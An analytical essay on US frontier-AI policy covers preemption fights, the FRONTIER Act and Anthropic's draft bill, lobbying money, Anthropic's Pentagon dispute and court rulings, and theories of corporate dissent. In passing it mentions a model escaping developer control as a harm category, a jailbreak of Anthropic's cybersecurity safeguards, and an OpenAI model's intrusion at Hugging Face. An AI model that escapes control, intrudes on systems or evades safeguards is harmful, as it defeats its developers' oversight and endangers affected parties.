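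On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, though the result had been less certain than the margin suggests. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, had agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor. The compromise would have cut the moratorium's term to five years and exempted some laws protecting children, artists and workers. In *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the new language "fixes nothing". Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in moving to strike the whole clause. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, Cruz and almost every other supporter voted to strike it as well.

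Anthropic deserves only a small part of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it in May, three weeks before Amodei's article, and 17 Republican governors did so in late June. Child-safety groups and musicians were also lobbying against it. Republicans controlled the Senate, so the moratorium's opponents needed Republican votes, and Republican senators have more reason to listen to their own governors than to a San Francisco AI company. Amodei's article made it harder to argue that nobody could build frontier AI under state regulation, but the moratorium would probably have failed without the article.

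### Preemption after the moratorium

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that preemption might soon return in a new form. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach it to the defence bill in late 2025. LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out that outside a budget bill, Republicans would need about seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Preemption therefore had to come with federal safety rules that some Democrats would accept.

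In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it found too burdensome. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The White House also asked Congress for a statute. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the statute's main targets were state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety or that make them liable for catastrophic harm.

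Several proposals appeared within ten days that June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required outside verification of the largest labs and suspended state laws on frontier models for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

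Anthropic followed on 10 June with its own framework, saying Congress should not preempt state law without passing a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today" (quoted in The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Under the framework, labs would test their models, publish summaries, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator and protect their model weights. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would be tied to a lab's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

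By then OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted preemption in principle. They disagreed about how much federal protection Congress should have to provide in return.

### The letter on open-weight models

Curi reported that Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign the July 2026 open letter supporting open-weight models. Not signing is weaker evidence of disagreement than a public objection. A company may leave a letter unsigned because it dislikes one sentence or has little to gain, and it may still belong to an association that signed.

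The policy dispute behind the letter predates it. Supporters of open weights argue that researchers can study a model properly only if they can run it themselves, and that hospitals, universities and small firms shouldn't depend on a few suppliers that can raise prices or cut off access. They also worry that if American labs keep their models closed, developers elsewhere will build on Chinese models. Opponents point out that a lab can't recall a model's weights once it publishes them, and that anyone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. With a closed model, the lab can suspend a customer who misuses it or repair a safeguard that fails.

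The split also matches the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it competes with open ones that customers can run cheaply. Companies that sell chips or rent out computers gain when more organisations run models for themselves. Anthropic had also accused the Chinese company Alibaba that summer of training its AI on Claude's answers. Some researchers suspected that Anthropic really wanted Washington to ban Chinese open-weight models, which many American businesses use. Its absence from the letter is consistent with that suspicion, and equally with a sincere worry about safeguards.

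### What the FRONTIER Act would do

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of their June draft's rules for frontier models, with two more sponsors from each party, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those below it:

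- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks.
- A *large* one has also had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has.
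- A *very large* one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license these verifiers, which would report at least every six months. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned about the problem and the lab had ignored the warning. This rule is meant to stop verifiers from winning business by being lenient.

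The standard verifiers would apply is looser than it sounds. A lab would pass if its precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could approve a model with a real chance of causing a disaster.

The Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model, including one that a lab uses only internally:

1. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a referral.
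2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The lab gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a new finding.
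5. The lab can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before that, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But an order would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because it would bind the developer and people who knowingly act with the developer, not strangers who have downloaded a copy.

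In exchange, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The preemption clause would also appear to cover the outside evaluations that Massachusetts is considering. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws. The June draft's preemption would have lasted three years, but the Act's has no end date.

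The advocacy group ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gave the bill a mixed review. One weakness is that the under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but never lower them. If researchers learn to build dangerous models with less computing and money, as they have with most AI capabilities, the Act would not cover some of them until Congress amended it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress had not enacted it by early December, and it will lapse if the session ends in January without a vote.

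### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile given a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft included outside evaluators, a way to block models and preemption of state laws, but it gave the government less power over the labs.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them, and must find them independent of the industry | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
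| Standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments | Commerce has no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| Who may block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| What Commerce must show | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | A full case in court, where the judge owes no deference to Commerce or the evaluators |
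| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| State laws overridden | Disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, incident reports | The same subjects, plus any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The thresholds match, but the kinds of danger differ slightly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft as requiring the harm to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also counts chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

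Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His argument is strong because, as in the Massachusetts proposal, the lab would choose and pay its evaluator. The fee could not depend on the result, but the lab could decline to rehire a harsh evaluator.

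Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the court had to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also stopped states from suspending models, so he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Hashim (2026) added in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that only Congress could have tightened the rules later, although Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly.

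Hashim also said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways: it had good provisions on labs' security, and it addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research.

### The company's defence

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics that weekend in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the company's June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He admitted that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

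On blocking, Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had recent reason to worry about abuse, because a Trump administration export-control directive had led it to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone earlier in the year. In its commentary on the June House draft, LawAI had argued that using authorities not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, was a serious problem that Congress should fix. But the FRONTIER Act would also fix much of that problem. It limits how long each order lasts, gives the lab a hearing and makes the act's procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

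The main difference between the two bills is that the FRONTIER Act keeps a model off while the sides argue, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it on until a judge acts. Cimino compared the draft's procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those powers address ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop the model first. If Commerce wrongly stops a model, the lab loses weeks of revenue and its customers lose a service, but the damage could be far larger if a court is slow to stop a dangerous one. That favours the FRONTIER Act for severe risks, provided officials don't use the orders to punish companies they dislike.

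Cimino's defence of the harm thresholds was better. He said that Anthropic had taken them from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so critics who think they are too high should object to both bills. Mowshowitz thought they were too high, and cited the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face as a test case. An intrusion that kills nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage would fall below the thresholds in both bills.

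Amodei published a new outline for federal legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Cimino had said in October that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. The outline is therefore more ambitious than the draft, but it only lists principles, while the draft contained clauses that Congress could have enacted.

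### Why the usual dissenter wrote a weaker bill

The draft would count as a break with the industry in favor of looser rules only if Anthropic's peers had jointly accepted something stricter. It still complicates Anthropic's reputation for seeking more regulation than the other labs do.

Anthropic's draft was weaker than what the company had asked for in public. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier AI needed regulation like that of aircraft. He proposed that either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects should test the models "according to certain standards". Evaluators that certify themselves, as in the draft, do not fit that description. The draft was arguably too weak to justify preempting state law under the condition Anthropic set in June.

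The draft was more consistent with Anthropic's earlier lobbying. When the company negotiated over California's SB 1047 in 2024, it also opposed a new agency and penalties before any harm had occurred. Two years later it again wanted outside checks and public reports, and again resisted giving officials much power to set standards or stop a release. It has been more willing than its rivals to accept scrutiny, but cautious about letting a regulator overrule it. Reporting is a relatively small burden for a lab that already writes reports, while an order to withdraw its best model could be very expensive. Commercial interest and distrust of officials would therefore both lead to the text that Anthropic wrote.

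Cimino also offered a tactical explanation. Some members of Congress will not vote for AI legislation unless it limits state or federal regulation. But Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan had already found two other Republican sponsors for a stronger bill. A weaker bill from the lab most associated with safety could give opponents of the FRONTIER Act a respectable alternative.

In September, Semafor described a separate Senate bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and said that labs were commenting on the draft. By late October the senators were close to a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The report did not explain the disagreements, so Anthropic may have wanted either stronger or weaker rules. Either way, it evidently has more influence over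 this bill than it had over the moratorium in 2025.

### Money in elections

The companies and their executives are also trying to influence who writes these laws. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who want one light national standard in place of state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who donated with his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donation is less direct evidence of OpenAI's position than a corporate gift would be.

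In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up to support AI safeguards. The company said the group would oppose preemption unless Congress passed stronger protections, and would support export controls on chips. Leading the Future had raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave, though Public First Action was seeking other donors. Public First Action is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, and the $20 million is public knowledge because Anthropic announced it. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic also intended to put substantial money behind its proposal for testing frontier models.

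Early results were mixed. In March a super PAC linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her Democratic primary. In Illinois that month, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. Both sides choose candidates partly because they expect them to win, so their success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

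The elections are also a poor measure of what voters think about AI law. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities, not his AI bill. Other legislators could still see that sponsoring such a bill might bring millions of dollars in advertising against them.

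## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The labs have lost little beyond money and goodwill by lobbying over state and federal bills. Anthropic took a larger risk in February 2026, when it refused a contract term that the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted all its AI suppliers to accept. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its models. Two federal courts have since reviewed that response, and they disagree about why the government acted.

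### The terms in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar awards that summer. Anthropic's usage policy for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without human approval. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and could not see how the Pentagon used its models.

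In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

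Amodei gave different reasons for restricting Claude's use in autonomous weapons and in surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, so a better model might remove that objection. He objected to surveillance because he argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into profiles of millions of people. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not have prevented this.

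Meanwhile, the Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

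On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

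### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

xAI had agreed to the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and said that it had the same two red lines. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes. It barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and its surveillance clause mostly restated existing law.

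After employees and customers criticised the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it in early March. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly describes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as unintended uses, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

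OpenAI's amended wording on surveillance comes close to what Anthropic wanted, although the meaning of "intentional" is open to dispute. The two companies differ more on weapons. Anthropic wanted to prohibit autonomous killing even where it was legal, while OpenAI's clause depends on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI maintains that its contract locks in the current standards, but the excerpts it published do not clearly do so.

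OpenAI may nevertheless be better able than Anthropic to enforce its terms. It said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety software and have employees with security clearances involved, whereas Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to obey the contract. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". No public evidence shows how well the arrangement has worked.

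### What a supply chain risk designation does

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or use for spying. The usual fear is that a hostile state has hidden malicious code in equipment that the government buys. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws:

- **Section 3252**, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.
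- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018**, or FASCSA, covers information technology more broadly. It concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to disrupt or deny its use.

Both require the Secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in a September 2025 case involving Acronis, a Swiss software company.

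Hegseth claimed more power than either law gave him. His post said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this. The formal designations kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. MeriTalk explained that contractors could not use its models in defence work but could still use them elsewhere. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

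### Two rulings on the same events

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the 2018 law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the two public orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still exclude it. The two courts issued their final rulings a month apart.

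| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges reviewed | The Section 3252 designation, and Trump's and Hegseth's orders | The FASCSA designation |
| Whether Anthropic fits the definition | No, because the law targets covert sabotage and Anthropic stated its terms openly | Yes, because the law covers anyone who can deny a product's function, whatever the motive |
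| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No, it should have had notice beforehand | Yes, notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1 |

The rulings conflict on the government's motive, since both courts examined the same few weeks. They do not conflict on the definition of a supply chain risk, because the two laws use different words. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

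Katsas concluded that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but had not caused the company's exclusion. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that he relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. When Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded the company only after Amodei refused the term.

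Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and that nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute reached the press. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, in which he said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would have wanted to sign with a company he believed might sabotage military software.

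Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic would have kept its contracts if it had accepted the term. The timeline doesn't explain why the government did so much more than cancel them, and Michael's memo is direct evidence that the public criticism mattered. Anthropic's refusal of the term could plausibly explain the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for Trump's order, which also applied to agencies with no military role.

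The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Katsas answered that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes their behaviour in training. He added that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In one such case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

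Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the FASCSA designation stands until it does. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

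### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that elected officials, rather than an unelected company such as Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

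Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, a commander might have had to wait for an executive's answer during an attack. If several suppliers each set its own red lines, planners would also have to track which software they could use for which mission.

Until a court hears the case, "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers approve, as with the NSA's bulk collection of call records. A model's developer may know more than its customer about when the model fails, and a warning that Claude is not ready to fire weapons is partly an engineering judgement. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

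The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and everyone in the case agreed that the Pentagon could do so, as Lin noted in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The harder question was whether it also needed the designation. Cancelling its own contracts with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from its contractors' systems, and Katsas thought Hegseth could make a clean break rather than examine each contractor's use of it. Lin wrote that ordinary procurement rules can restrict subcontractors too, and that the Pentagon had not explained why those rules were inadequate.

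### Who supported Anthropic, and why

In the main D.C. Circuit case, outside groups and individuals filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, and Thayer filed the only one supporting the government. The trade associations ITI, TechNet, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association filed jointly for Anthropic there and in California. OpenAI and Google pay dues to ITI, so they were helping to fund Anthropic's defence while holding Pentagon contracts of the kind Anthropic had lost.

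The associations were defending a company's right to refuse, which their other members might need one day. Apple's rivals had done much the same during its dispute with the FBI. Jones (2026) wrote in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* that their briefs warned against using a tool meant for foreign adversaries as retaliation after a dispute. CCIA's statement on the ruling took no position on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The associations also told Lin that their members were losing contracts and having to rebuild products that used Claude.

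The associations that supported Anthropic still disagreed with it on other policies. TechNet and CCIA had resisted the California safety bill that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, and Anthropic left ITI over chip exports less than six months after ITI first defended it.

Some supporters did endorse limits on military AI. Microsoft, an investor in Anthropic, filed its own brief in California, asking the court to block the designation and saying that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. Catholic theologians argued that Anthropic's position is consistent with Catholic teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI.

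OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. But OpenAI, Google and xAI did not file briefs in their own names or give up contracts in solidarity. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Claude. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

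### What the refusal cost and what it changed

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, including the agreement worth up to $200 million. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many other agencies had stopped using Claude or begun to do so. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

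Anthropic predicted much larger losses. It told the California court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had reason to emphasise the worst case. Its business also kept growing. In April it said its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about a third of one percent of the April figure.

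These figures do not show that defying the government does a company little harm. Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's growth after March because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. Without the injunction, cloud companies and other large customers with defence contracts might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic still faces some pressure. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

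Anthropic also benefited from the publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store the weekend after the designation. Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's technology too. News outlets reported in April that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and Amodei talked with White House officials about working together on it.

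OpenAI's March amendment on surveillance was the clearest change in a rival's terms. It narrowed what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models, at least on paper. OpenAI was responding to its own staff and customers, who were comparing its contract with the one Anthropic had just refused. No rival is known to have obtained a prohibition on autonomous weapons as strict as Anthropic's. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March to limit both uses, but Congress had not enacted it by early December.

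The D.C. Circuit's decision has made it harder for contractors to refuse the government's terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the government could now treat openly negotiated licence terms as a security threat. A company that wants to keep similar restrictions risks exclusion as well as the loss of a sale.

### The June export directive

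On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a separate dispute about whether the models were safe to release. Anthropic had kept an earlier version of Mythos from wide release because of its hacking abilities, then released Fable publicly with cybersecurity safeguards. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the jailbreak (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

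Anthropic replied that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. BNN Bloomberg's *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported that more than 50 security leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. They said that rival models had similar abilities and that the order deprived defenders of useful tools.

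The lost access to Fable and Mythos doesn't count as a consequence of refusing the Pentagon's terms. The order had a separate stated reason, and a lab that had accepted every term could still have released a model with a faulty safeguard. The dispute may, however, have made officials less patient with Anthropic in June.

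## What predicts which company will break ranks?

Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but endorsing California's SB 53 did it very little harm. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied dissent that does a firm little harm, in which it asks for a rule that it can bear more easily than its competitors can. Their theories are less useful when dissent hurts the firm. In those cases, the beliefs of founders, staff and owners probably matter more.

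### Firms that profit from costly rules

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that raising competitors' costs has clear advantages over predatory pricing, where a large firm cuts prices until its competitors close. The large firm does not have to lose money first. It also gains if its competitors survive, because their higher costs make them sell less, which lets the large firm raise its prices. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts competitors out and costs the large firm almost nothing.

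"Raising Rivals' Costs" models an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit and $2 to the dominant firm's, but the price rises by only $6 because some customers buy less. The dominant firm then earns $4 more on each unit it sells. Supporting such a rule benefits the dominant firm less when customers can easily do without the product, because the price then hardly rises.

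In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard used a similar idea to explain why some American companies lobbied for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited carbon emissions and made companies hold permits for them. In her model, two firms compete and a rule raises their costs by different amounts. The firm with the smaller increase takes customers from the other, but its profits rise only if its cost increase is less than half its competitor's.

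In Kennard's model, with one choice of values, two identical firms each earn a profit of 100. A rule that adds 2 to the first firm's unit cost and 6 to the second's raises the first firm's profit to about 114 and cuts the second's to about 44. If the rule instead adds 4 to the first firm's unit cost and still adds 6 to the second's, the first firm's profit falls to about 87. A firm with only a slight cost advantage should therefore oppose the rule along with everyone else.

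The energy company Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004, then found that the standard hurt competitors with older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it campaigned for a stricter one. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which got most of its smelting power from hydroelectric dams, supported the 2009 climate bill, while Noranda, a producer that relied on coal power, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed.

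Kennard tested the theory on publicly traded American firms. She identified 8,216, but gaps in the data reduced her two main samples to 2,722 and 531. She counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She measured how many of each firm's competitors were in areas that relied heavily on coal power, or that had coal reserves, since the bill would probably cost those competitors more. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill than firms overall. A firm's own exposure to coal had no clear effect. Kennard warns that these results are correlations, so firms with competitors in coal regions may have had other reasons to support the bill.

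For AI law, this theory fits the Massachusetts evaluations better than SB 53. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the law probably did not cost them twice as much as it cost Anthropic. The best test would be to compare the labs' compliance costs, which they have not published.

### When firms lobby alone

An industry may also lack a common interest to begin with. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, studied when American firms lobby on trade by themselves rather than through associations. They matched 3,448 lobbying clients to industries and found that individual firms accounted for about two-thirds of an industry's lobbying spending in 1999–2001, on average. They then compared industries using a Tobit regression, a method for outcomes with fixed limits, such as a share between 0 and 100%.

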